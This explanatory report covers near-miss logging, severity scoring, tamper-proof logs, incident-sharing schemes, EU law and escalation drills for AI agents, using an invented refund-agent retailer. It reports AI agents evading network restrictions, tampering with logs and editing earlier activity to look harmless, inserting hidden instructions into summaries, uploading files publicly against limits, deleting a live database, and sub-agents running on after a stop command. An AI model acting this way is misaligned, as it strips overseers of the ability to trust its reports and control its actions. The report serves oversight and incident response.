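| Severity | Actual 0, potential 1 |
| Versions and permissions | Model release of 3 November, instructions version 31, lookup tool version 8. The agent could pay up to $200 without approval |
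| Causes in the system | The instructions don't require the agent to confirm a customer's identity |
| Causes in the context | The lookup tool returned only one of two matching customers |
| The agent's errors | It treated a matching name as proof of identity |
| Signs of an attacker | None so far. The fraud team has not finished checking |
| Evidence | Trajectory 88214, the chat, and payment processor entry 5573 |
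| Owner and next step | Payments engineer to correct the lookup tool by Friday |

The most useful field is probably what stopped the mistake. In this example it was chance, so the retailer can't count on the same protection next time. If a rule had stopped the refund, the event would be some evidence that the controls work.

"Harm found" is a better label than "harm", because an investigation may be incomplete. AISI similarly writes that it has not identified any harm. The entry for versions needs to record those in use at the time of the event, since the supplier may update the model before anyone investigates. The October guidance also recommends preserving the model itself and its environment as far as an investigation requires, according to The Vanguard USA. A retailer that rents its model can only ask the supplier how long old versions stay available.

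Staff should base the description of a near miss on tool calls and payment records, and record the agent's summary only as an unverified claim. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI found several cases where its models inserted instructions into summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from the user.

The retailer also has to decide what counts as one event. AISI's 19 actions came from 10 runs, and most belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent. The retailer should likewise record a thief's 30 refunds as one event with 30 payments attached, or one fraud will look like many in the log.

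A form with 16 fields will discourage people from reporting. If each form took 20 minutes, the eight real blocks a day would take 2 hours and 40 minutes to report. Software can fill in the times, versions and links, so the person reporting only has to write a sentence about what looked wrong. The full analysis can be limited to events that are of a new kind or could have been serious.

### Scoring what could have happened

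The October guidance calls for severity scores but leaves the details to future work, so deployers need their own scale. The retailer could use this one, with invented limits:

- **0:** no loss.
- **1:** a loss of up to $1,000, or damage to one customer's records.
- **2:** a loss of up to $50,000, or damage to as many as 1,000 customers' records.
- **3:** anything worse.

Each event then gets one score for what happened and another for what could have happened. If the log held only the first score, nearly every near miss would get a 0, the same as a false alarm.

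OpenAI's experience shows how a lack of visible damage can mislead people. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot service. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that when OpenAI looked for similar cases, it found that its monitoring had not given all of them the expected severity rating. In some cases, the agent's failure to get the information it wanted had counted as a sign that the access attempt had failed, although requests had reached outside services. In the September case, monitoring raised the alarm after about 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours.

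AISI assessed each of its 19 actions by its potential to cause harm, but potential harm has no natural limit. A reviewer can imagine a wrong $40 refund leading to a lawsuit and the end of the company. If reviewers score that way, they will give everything a 3 and the scores will be useless.

Estimates of the potential loss from a near miss vary less when everyone answers the same question: what would the loss have been if whatever stopped the event had failed, every other protection had worked as usual, and the agent had only its actual permissions?

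| Event at the retailer | Actual | Potential | Reason for the potential score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The $180 refund to the wrong Maria Lopez, cancelled in time | 0 | 1 | $180 lost |
| A thief's refunds, held after two payments | 1 | 2 | $5,700 lost |
| A blocked attempt to delete all customer records, with separate backups | 0 | 2 | A day's edits lost for 900 customers |
| The same attempt, with the backups on the same volume | 0 | 3 | All records lost |

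The agent does the same thing in both deletion attempts. Only the backups differ, as PocketOS discovered, so the person scoring the attempts has to understand the systems as well as read the log.

The higher score should determine how quickly the retailer investigates. A potential 3 might need a manager the same day, even if nothing was lost. The question understates the risk when two protections are likely to fail together, for example because the agent and its monitor run on the same model. Reviewers should score such a pair as one protection. Frequency matters too, because a mistake that scores 1 and happens every day can cost more in a year than a single 2.

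### Keeping the logs long enough and out of reach

If the companies had deleted their logs after 30 days, they would probably have found neither the false tip nor the Australian breach. Even 90 days can be too short. TechRadar reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

Privacy is a better reason than storage cost for the retailer to delete logs. The logs contain names, addresses, complaints and sometimes details about customers' health, and European data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. A leak could do more harm than most of the refunds the logs cover. Storage is cheap. If each action produces 20 kilobytes of log (an invented figure), a year of logs takes up about 73 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

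One compromise is to keep different parts of a trajectory for different periods. The retailer might keep the sequence of tool calls, amounts and results for 18 months, with codes in place of names, and the full conversations for six months. But codes can hide the cause of a mistake. If the two customers called Maria Lopez become customer 5519 and customer 8240, nobody can see why the agent confused them. When someone reports a near miss, the software should save the original trajectory in a restricted folder and delete it once investigators no longer need it.

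Organisations that deploy a hosted agent may not hold its full trajectory. TechRadar points out that the supplier keeps it, while the customer holds the audit logs of its own systems. The contract should state how long the supplier keeps trajectories and how quickly it will hand one over.

An agent that can edit its log can remove evidence of what it did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs as part of trying to trick the software that scored them. In AISI's test, when people challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

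The retailer should send each log entry straight to a store that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes, under an account the agent has no credentials for. It should also compare the stored entries with records that somebody else creates. If the agent's log has 412 refunds on Tuesday and the payment processor's ledger has 415, a person needs to look for the other three, even if no customer has complained.

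## What near misses can teach, and how they are shared

The argument for keeping a log of near misses is that they happen much more often than accidents and have many of the same causes, so an organisation can fix a fault before it does harm. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's.

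### Heinrich's ratio and its critics

The best-known figures behind the argument come from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the American insurer Travelers. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers have often drawn the ratio as a pyramid and inferred that reducing the number of no-injury accidents at the base will reduce major injuries in proportion.

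Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, sets out the main objections in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). Nobody can check Heinrich's original records, and it is hard to see how anyone in the 1920s could have counted accidents that hurt no one and usually left no paperwork. Serious accidents also don't fall at the same rate as minor ones. Manuele cites American workers' compensation figures for 1999 to 2003, when claims below $2,000 became 34% less frequent but claims above $50,000 only 7% less frequent.

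Severe accidents can also have quite different causes from minor injuries such as slips and falls. BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on personal injuries before 2005, when operators overfilled a distillation tower and the resulting explosion killed 15 workers. The inquiry panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rate for evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

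Figures from health care suggest a similar imbalance between harmless and harmful events, but not a fixed ratio. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. This estimate is so close to Heinrich's number that it may not be an independent measurement.

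The claim about shared causes has better support than the ratio. *Accident versus near miss causation* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2004) compared injuries, damage and near misses on British railways, and found that only three of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency between them.

A near miss is good evidence about accidents that would happen the same way. When the retailer's agent almost refunds the wrong Maria Lopez, the retailer learns something about every refund that depends on the same lookup tool, including the expensive ones. It learns almost nothing about whether the agent would use a stray password to delete a database. If the log contains 200 cases of confused names and one stray password, the password deserves its own investigation.

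### Why a count is not a rate

The number of reports in a log depends on how much work the agent does, how often that work nearly causes harm, and how many of those events somebody reports:

reports = actions × near misses per action × share reported

Suppose the retailer's staff file 60 near-miss reports in October and 120 in November. Any of three changes could explain the increase (all figures are invented, and each month has 30 days):

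| | Actions | Near misses per 10,000 actions | Near misses | Share reported | Reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October | 300,000 | 8 | 240 | 25% | 60 |
| November, if the agent has become more dangerous | 300,000 | 16 | 480 | 25% | 120 |
| November, if the retailer has added a second agent | 600,000 | 8 | 480 | 25% | 120 |
| November, if staff have become more candid | 300,000 | 8 | 240 | 50% | 120 |

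The retailer can get the number of actions from its logs. To estimate the share of near misses that get reported, it can take a random sample of blocked actions and check how many of the real near misses in it were reported. If one block in six is a real near miss, a sample of 240 blocks will contain about 40. If 10 of those were reported, the share is about 25%, but with so few cases the true figure could easily be anywhere from 14% to 40%.

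Even an accurate near-miss rate is ambiguous, because better controls turn incidents into near misses. Suppose the controls stop 8 of the agent's 10 harmful actions a day. If an improvement lets them stop 9, near misses rise to 9 and the harmful actions that get through fall from 2 to 1. If a fault means they stop only 5, near misses fall to 5 and the harmful actions that get through rise from 2 to 5. The retailer should therefore always read the near-miss figure alongside the figure for actual harm.

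The number of near misses an organisation records can depend more on how willing people are to report them than on how dangerous the work is. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units and found that those with more open leadership recorded more medication errors. This was probably because nurses there were more willing to discuss mistakes, although eight units is a small sample. A manager who gets a bonus for reducing near misses could lower the count by discouraging people from reporting them.

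Public counts of AI incidents have the same weakness. In the TechRadar essay, Mitiga's co-founder writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, but puts the likely number above 80. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts, as Anthropic did, will have more cases to disclose than one that doesn't search them.

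### Mistaking luck for safety

People who have seen a near miss often become more willing to take the same risk. In an experiment from Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), students, NASA staff and space contractors read about a manager who skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw because time was short. Each participant read one of three endings: the spacecraft worked, the flaw caused a problem but the sun happened to be in a position that saved the mission, or the flaw caused a problem and the craft was lost because of the sun's position.

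The manager made the same decisions in all three versions. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, but much lower after the loss.

In another experiment, students operating a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on. The forecast gave a 95% chance of a severe storm, which would have a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Half the students also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. According to Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), about three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

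When the experimenters asked, both groups put the risk of a storm wrecking the rover at 40%. The students with the lucky rover who drove on hadn't lowered their estimate and were just more comfortable with the risk. Their run of escapes was some evidence that the storms were less dangerous than forecast, since a rover with a 40% chance of being wrecked in each storm would survive three in a row only about 22% of the time.

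OpenAI resumed its evaluations three days after an internal service failed, and not long afterwards its agents broke into Hugging Face. The decision to resume at least resembles the pattern described above, though outsiders can't tell how the people involved weighed the earlier warning.

How people describe a near miss can affect whether they become more or less cautious. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling. People took fewer precautions when they saw an earlier event as a disaster that did not happen, and more when they saw it as one that almost happened. Most of these choices were hypothetical, so the effect may be smaller in a working organisation.

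For the retailer, this argues for summarising the Maria Lopez case as "a stranger would have received $180 if the customer hadn't happened to mention the last digits of her card" rather than "wrong refund, caught in time, no loss". The review could also have colleagues read what the agent did and which controls were in place, then decide whether the setup was acceptable, before they learn whether the money went out.

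The review should still note which controls worked. If the $200 rule stops a bad refund, the retailer has some reason to trust the rule. If the retailer treats every such block as a near-catastrophe, it will keep lowering its thresholds and end up asking people to review everything.

### What makes people report

The TWA crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which takes reports from pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. Its rules give them good reasons to write in:

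- **A separate recipient.** The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and has no power over anyone's licence.
- **Confidentiality.** NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to the database. Reports of accidents and crimes don't get this protection.
- **Limited immunity.** The FAA can't use a report against the person who sent it. If it learns of the violation some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported to NASA within 10 days. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and must be the first that the FAA has found in five years.
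- **Visible results.** NASA sends alerts about hazards to people who can fix them and publishes a monthly newsletter based on the reports.

The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, an average of about 40,000 a year. All four rules probably contributed to its success, but nobody has tested them separately.

Surveys in health care suggest that protection and feedback both affect whether people report. Wei and Heim cite one in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports, though that doesn't prove they would. *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (2006), an Australian survey by Sue Evans and colleagues, found that the barrier doctors and nurses named most often was a lack of feedback, mentioned by 58% of the doctors and 62% of the nurses. The retailer can fix this with little effort by telling each person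 who reports a near miss what changed as a result, or why nothing did.

It also helps to let several kinds of people report. In the longer version of their study, Wei and Heim (2025) count eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of aviation workers. They also describe research on aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife, which found that air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added detail to another 7% that others had already sent in.

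Copying ASRS has not always worked. American railways have a similar confidential system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and some left because they thought it ineffective. Railway workers can use their system only if their employer takes part, whereas pilots can report to NASA without their airline's agreement.

### When the mistake is the software's

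An agent has no professional licence to lose by reporting a mistake, and software can record its tool calls without its cooperation. In Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, Justin Boitano of the chipmaker Nvidia compares the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, to an aircraft's flight recorder. On that view, the retailer has little need for voluntary reports of near misses.

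But the recorder can't show why the lookup tool returned only one of two matching customers, who let the agent pay $200 without approval, or why a reviewer approved a refund to the wrong card. The people who know may expect to be blamed, and they can avoid that by saying "the AI made a mistake", which sounds like a complete explanation and names nobody.

The protection should therefore cover the people who configured, approved or supervised the agent. The retailer could promise not to discipline anyone who reports within 10 days that their own setting or decision contributed to a near miss. The promise would exclude deliberate acts, such as switching off the monitor to clear a backlog, and would not affect what the retailer owes its customers. The drawback is smaller than it was in aviation, because the logs will often reveal the event anyway. The retailer mainly loses the chance to punish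 an honest mistake, and in return it may learn why the mistake happened.

Punishment can cause a similar problem with models. If developers train a model against every bad action they catch, it may learn to avoid getting caught. National Law Review reports that the October guidance from the American agencies asks developers to recover from training incidents without reinforcing the bad behaviour or making it harder to detect later. Most deployers don't train their models, so the effect of punishment on people matters more for them.

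### Mandatory and voluntary schemes

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. Mandatory schemes usually cover severe harm and send reports to a regulator that can impose penalties. Near-miss schemes are usually voluntary and work better when the recipient can't punish anyone. Few systems try to do both, because the threat of a fine discourages the candour needed to learn from incidents.

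Mandatory reporting can improve behaviour as well as provide information. Wei and Heim cite a study of American data breaches in which a duty to report to state attorneys general cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, perhaps because companies took more care. The wording of the duty also matters. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

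A legal duty to report also has drawbacks. Companies that expect a lawsuit may deliberately keep fewer records, and overlapping duties waste time. In cybersecurity, 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them. Wei and Heim did not weigh all the drawbacks of such schemes against the benefits. They also doubt that aviation's voluntary model will transfer easily to AI, where developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details.

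Their comparison also supports separating compulsory from voluntary reporting within an organisation. The retailer could require staff to report any loss above $1,000 to the manager responsible, and let them report near misses voluntarily to someone who doesn't supervise them. If all reporting were voluntary, the retailer would miss losses that somebody wanted to hide. Requiring staff to report every near miss would create a lot of paperwork, and the reports probably wouldn't be very candid.

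### The SAFE proposal and other ways to share

Companies can't learn from a lesson that another company keeps to itself, as United and TWA found. In July 2026, days after the Hugging Face break-in became public, Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and other organisations that now has more than 100 members. On 4 August the alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation, the non-profit that runs the alliance, gives NASA's aviation system as an example of what it has in mind in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

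Members would report cases in which an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that this is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. An agent's belief that it was in a simulation would not excuse them from reporting. The deadlines, according to Axios and Cybersecurity Dive, are:

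- **As soon as possible:** notify the organisations affected. Customers must hear of a credible exposure of their data within 72 hours.
- **Four business days:** send SAFE a confidential first report.
- **30 days:** publish a preliminary factual report, where security and legal constraints allow.
- **90 days:** report on the repairs.

SAFE copies much of what worked in aviation. Reports would be confidential, no single company would control the findings, and members would receive benefits such as tests and detection rules. But it offers no legal protection to companies that report, and it calls for a public account within a month. Joining would also be voluntary, an arrangement that failed on the railways.

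The alliance is relying on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about threats. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been very little pushback. In Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (October 2026), Nvidia's Mark Weatherford conceded that some companies will always ask whether sharing is in their interest. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the four companies whose disclosures Mitiga's co-founder counted, had not joined.

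The Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments in September, and there has been no sign of its adoption since. Deployers can't send reports to SAFE yet, but they can already use the draft's list of evidence to preserve after an incident: prompts, records of the agent's steps, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. For the retailer, the draft's rule on confidential information might cover an agent that emailed one customer's records to another, but it would not cover an agent that paid a refund twice.

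In the United States, organisations can also report to the government. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a control incident, so a refund agent that split payments to avoid review could qualify. National Law Review explains that organisations should first make any reports the law requires, then voluntarily share incidents and near misses with two specialist centres, at NIST and the NSA. The agencies want to know what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it compromised.

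Neither centre regulates retailers, so retailers should find it easier to be candid with them. But the guidance doesn't address legal privilege, which can keep an investigation's findings out of court, so a company's lawyers may advise it to send as little as possible. Many of the arrangements for sharing are also unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from 2 November, lists incident information sharing as future work, and MeriTalk reports plans for a group in which organisations would exchange lessons.

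Companies can also publish what went wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes the framework that OpenAI released on 16 September 2026, under which staff report incidents to senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI disclosed six earlier incidents at the same time. In October 2025, a model that couldn't find a source uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and tried to cite it. In April 2026, agents that were supposed to use only local files had trouble sharing them, so one uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link. Deployers that read these two accounts can quickly block file-hosting sites.

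### What the law requires of deployers

The European Union's AI Act has the most specific duties for deployers, but they don't apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. As adopted in 2024, Article 26 requires a deployer of such a system to:

- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
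- monitor the system according to the provider's instructions
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- suspend the system, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose
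- inform the provider immediately of any serious incident, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If a deployer can't reach the provider, these rules apply to the deployer. A serious incident is one that leads to death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights. An ordinary near miss doesn't meet this definition, but it could reveal a risk that triggers the duty to suspend.

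The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act's timetable in July. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the part of the Act that contains Article 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its date may not have changed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those have been postponed, so it probably has little practical effect before those rules apply. Deployers should check the amended text before these dates, because the Omnibus changed more than the timetable.

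An agent that only issues refunds and edits customer records is probably not high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list that work. If the retailer also let the agent decide who may buy a sofa on credit, Article 26 could apply from December 2027.

Some duties already apply. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate their systems. A retailer that puts its own brand on a chatbot must also make sure customers know they are talking to an AI system. Outside Europe, Wei and Heim found in November 2025 that China, California and South Korea had reporting laws written specifically for general-purpose AI, though California's applies to frontier developers.

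Data protection law is more likely to affect the retailer's agent day to day. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't have to report. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring notification only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. If the agent emails one customer's address to another, the current rules apply as they would if an employee had sent it. If a filter stops the email before it leaves, there is no breach to report, and the only record will be in the retailer's own near-miss log.

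## Designing and running an escalation drill

A near-miss log records what almost went wrong, but the retailer can't use it to check whether its staff could stop the agent next time. *The AI Security Gap* reports a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers. Only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, and 56% didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system in a security incident.

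Having a written plan doesn't mean that an organisation is ready to use it. TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make* describes a survey of 600 senior security staff. Almost all of their organisations (99%) had a formal incident response plan, but 73% of respondents would not have been fully ready to carry it out the next day. They most lacked rehearsed escalation paths and a prior decision about who had authority. Sygnia, which ran the survey, sells help with incidents, so it benefits from this finding. But the October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA also now includes drills among its recommended preparations, as National Law Review notes.

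### What each form of drill can reveal

In a discussion exercise, usually called a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes a failure and the people responsible say what they would do. In a rehearsal, they carry out those actions in a copy of the system. A live test takes place during normal work and is either a seeded test or a planned failure, in which engineers deliberately break something to see how people and software respond.

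| | Discussion | Rehearsal in a copy | Live test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example for the refund agent | Staff talk through a run of wrong refunds | Staff stop an agent that is paying dummy refunds | Software adds a fake refund to the reviewers' queue, or an engineer switches off the monitor for five minutes |
| What it can reveal | Confusion about authority, missing phone numbers | Stop controls that don't work, forgotten credentials, slow steps | Whether anybody notices when they aren't expecting a problem |
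| What it can't reveal | Whether the controls work | Whether staff would notice on an ordinary day | How staff would handle a major failure, which would be too dangerous to cause |
| Main danger | False confidence | A copy that differs from the live system or can reach it | Harm to real customers |

Suppose an analyst says in a discussion that they would press the stop button, and everyone agrees. The team would need a rehearsal to find out that the button leaves a sub-agent running, and a live test to find out that the alert goes to an analyst who has left the company.

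SANS, which trains security staff, describes a July 2026 attack by an autonomous agent in which this last kind of step was missing. The details match the Hugging Face break-in. The company's systems raised alerts, but over a weekend and at the wrong severity, so nobody on call got a message. A discussion exercise would probably have started with the facilitator announcing the alert, skipping the step that failed.

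Live tests can reveal differences between organisations that look similar on paper. CISA ran simulated attacks against two organisations, and ExecutiveGov reports that one detected the testers early while the other never noticed them. The agency gave communication and organisational structure as much weight as security tools.

Starting with a discussion makes sense because it costs little and will reveal the obvious gaps. A retailer doesn't need to build a copy of its payment system to discover that its staff don't know who may stop the agent.

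### From one decision to a list of fixes

A drill should test a specific decision. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley interviews Howard Foard, who runs exercises at the consultancy Booz Allen and begins by asking clients why they want one. Another interviewee warns that people without a clear aim end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons". For the refund agent, the drill might test whether the supervisor on shift will stop all refunds when the evidence is incomplete, without first reaching the payments manager.

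The near-miss log is the best source for the scenario. Google's engineers practise with a role-play called the Wheel of Misfortune, and O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* suggests basing such sessions on real past incidents. Nobody can then object that the failure is far-fetched, and the log supplies realistic messages and tool calls. Near misses where only chance prevented harm, such as the $180 refund to the wrong Maria Lopez, are especially suitable. The facilitator should change some details so that staff who remember the case don't already know the answer.

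During the drill, the facilitator releases new information at set times. Each item should either force a decision or give the players a reason to change one. Hurley's examples include broken tools and a chief information officer stuck in a lift. Some items should depend on what the players do rather than the schedule. For instance, a stop button should fail when somebody presses it.

The players should be the people who would be on shift, doing their own jobs. If the best engineer never works on Sundays but joins a drill set on a Sunday evening, the results will be better than the real response would be. The facilitator releases information without helping, an observer writes down the times, and a safety controller's only job is to end the drill if it becomes dangerous. Somebody else has to cover real incidents during the drill.

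The copy of the system must not be able to affect anything outside it. PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment when it deleted the live database, and Claude sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police during an automated exercise. The retailer's copy therefore needs its own credentials and invented customers, and it must have no network connection to the payment processor or to outside email.

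A script can simulate a faulty agent by sending a fixed series of tool calls through the same control software the real agent uses. Every team then faces the same failure, and the retailer doesn't have to make a model misbehave. According to The Vanguard USA, the October guidance allows AI systems to attack an organisation's controls in tests, but only where actions outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems.

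Before the drill, everyone should agree on what counts as success. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?*, an opinion piece from October 2026, notes that one team may count an alert as a success while another requires somebody to investigate and contain the threat. It also recommends that organisations make a specific correction for each delay or missing piece of information, put someone in charge of it, and check whether it worked.

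### A 60-minute drill for the refund agent

This drill runs in a copy of the retailer's system, and all its details are invented. The lookup tool again returns only one of two customers with the same name, as if a software update had brought the fault back. The agent has three credentials: one for payments, one for customer records, and one that a sub-agent uses for scheduled refunds. The third is missing from the retailer's list.

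| Minute | What happens | What it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–4 | The facilitator explains that nothing in the drill can reach real customers, and that the words "real incident" suspend it. Players go to their usual desks | Whether everyone knows the safety limits |
| 5–6 | The agent starts paying two dummy refunds of $180 a minute. The first goes to the wrong customer, and so does every fourth one after it | Nothing yet. Each refund is below $200, matches the price of an order and goes to a different card, so no rule fires |
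| 7–10 | First alert: a customer called Maria Lopez writes that her refund hasn't arrived | Whether the supervisor checks the payment or assumes the bank is slow, which is the usual reason |
| 11–12 | A second Maria Lopez reports receiving $180 for a coat she never returned | Whether the supervisor connects the two messages |
| 13–15 | The payments manager, on secret instructions, doesn't answer the phone | Whether the supervisor pauses the agent anyway |
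| 16 | A colleague playing the head of customer service says that 50 customers are waiting, and asks for refunds to continue | Whether the supervisor gives in |
| 17–19 | The supervisor presses the stop button, or the facilitator does so at minute 19. The screen shows "Agent stopped", but the sub-agent keeps paying one refund a minute | Whether anybody checks the payment ledger |
| 20–22 | An engineer cuts the monitor's signal, so the alert screen goes quiet. After 60 seconds, a separate server should alert the engineer on call and withdraw the two credentials on the list | Whether the team takes the silence as good news |
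| 23–27 | The facilitator gives no new information | Whether the team looks for payments without prompting |
| 28–37 | If the team hasn't found the sub-agent, a third customer asks about a refund made after the agent supposedly stopped | Whether the team can find and stop what is still running |
| 38 | The facilitator ends the live part and shuts down anything still making payments | The safety controller's own stop control |
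| 39–43 | An engineer tries each of the three credentials with a $1 dummy refund or a small edit | Whether the team revoked them all |
| 44–46 | Each player writes down, alone, what they believed at minutes 10, 20 and 30 | What people knew, before hindsight changes their memory of it |
| 47–54 | The group compares these notes with the observer's timeline | Where information failed to reach someone |
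| 55–59 | The group lists the fixes. Each gets one owner, a date and a repeat test | Whether the drill leads to any changes |
| 60 | The safety controller confirms that the copy is off and that no dummy data has reached the live system | Whether the drill is really over |

The problems are realistic. OpenClaw's stop command doesn't end background processes, and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a startup that had to pause testing after a "kill switch" failed to stop its agent. The monitor outage comes just after the partial stop, when people are hoping for a quiet screen and are most likely to be misled by one.

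Four problems are plenty for an hour-long drill. With more, the observer would struggle to tell which one caused a delay. A team new to drills might start with only the ambiguous alert and the absent manager.

### What to time

The observer should time four stages separately, because they need different fixes. Here are invented results for one team:

| Measure | From | To | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
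| Time to notice | The first wrong refund, at minute 5 | The supervisor suspects the agent, at minute 12 | 7 minutes |
| Time to decide | Minute 12 | The supervisor decides to stop all refunds, at minute 17 | 5 minutes |
| Time to stop | Minute 17 | The last payment by any part of the agent, at minute 33 | 16 minutes |
| Time to confirm | Minute 33 | Someone checks the ledger and finds no new payments, at minute 36 | 3 minutes |
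| Credentials revoked | | | 2 of 3 |

The true time from the first wrong refund was 28 minutes, but the team would have recorded 12 if it had stopped the clock when it pressed the button. In those 28 minutes the agent paid 40 refunds, 10 of them to the wrong people, at a cost of $1,800. Four of those 10 went out after the screen showed "Agent stopped".

Costs like these help the retailer choose what to fix first. While the supervisor spent four minutes trying to reach the payments manager, the agent paid two wrong refunds, worth $360. Both faults need fixing, but the sub-agent comes first because its extra 16 minutes cost $720.

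The team stopped the sub-agent by ending its process but left its key active, so the engineer's $1 refund went through at minute 40. Asking the team whether it had finished would not have revealed this. SANS advises organisations to ask when they last replaced every credential "for real rather than on paper", and how long it took.

One drill is enough to prove that a key is missing from a list, but it is much weaker evidence of how supervisors behave, because a different supervisor might have pressed the button at minute 9. The retailer should run the drill with several shifts before concluding that its supervisors are too hesitant.

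The debrief might end with three fixes. A payments engineer adds the sub-agent's key to the list by Friday. The engineer on call changes the stop button so that it also ends sub-agents. The refunds supervisor rewrites the shift instructions so that pausing the agent comes first and the phone call second. The following week, someone other than these three repeats minutes 17 to 43 of the drill.

### Practising a false alarm

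If every drill contains a real failure, a team can score well by stopping the agent whenever anything looks odd, but on an ordinary day most alerts are false. So the retailer might run six drills a year and make two of them false alarms, without telling the players which.

A false-alarm drill can begin with the same message from Maria Lopez, but here the ledger shows that her refund went to the right card and the bank is slow. The second customer did return a coat, but her husband posted it and she had forgotten. The supervisor pauses refunds, checks both payments, restarts the agent and notes the reason.

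Pausing was reasonable on that evidence, so the observer shouldn't mark it as a mistake. They should measure the minutes between the pause and the restart, count the refunds that waited, and note whether the supervisor told everyone who had received the alert. An on-call engineer who isn't told may keep revoking credentials after the agent has restarted.

A supervisor can also stand down too early. Relieved to find that one refund was correct, they may restart the agent without checking the second. The facilitator could test for this with a version of the drill in which the first complaint has an innocent explanation and the second doesn't.

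### Seeded tests in everyday work

Drills take people away from their work, so most shifts will do only a few a year, but seeded tests can run every week. The study in which a vendor showed 1,053 testers a fake dangerous command was a seeded test, although it was run in a purpose-built environment.

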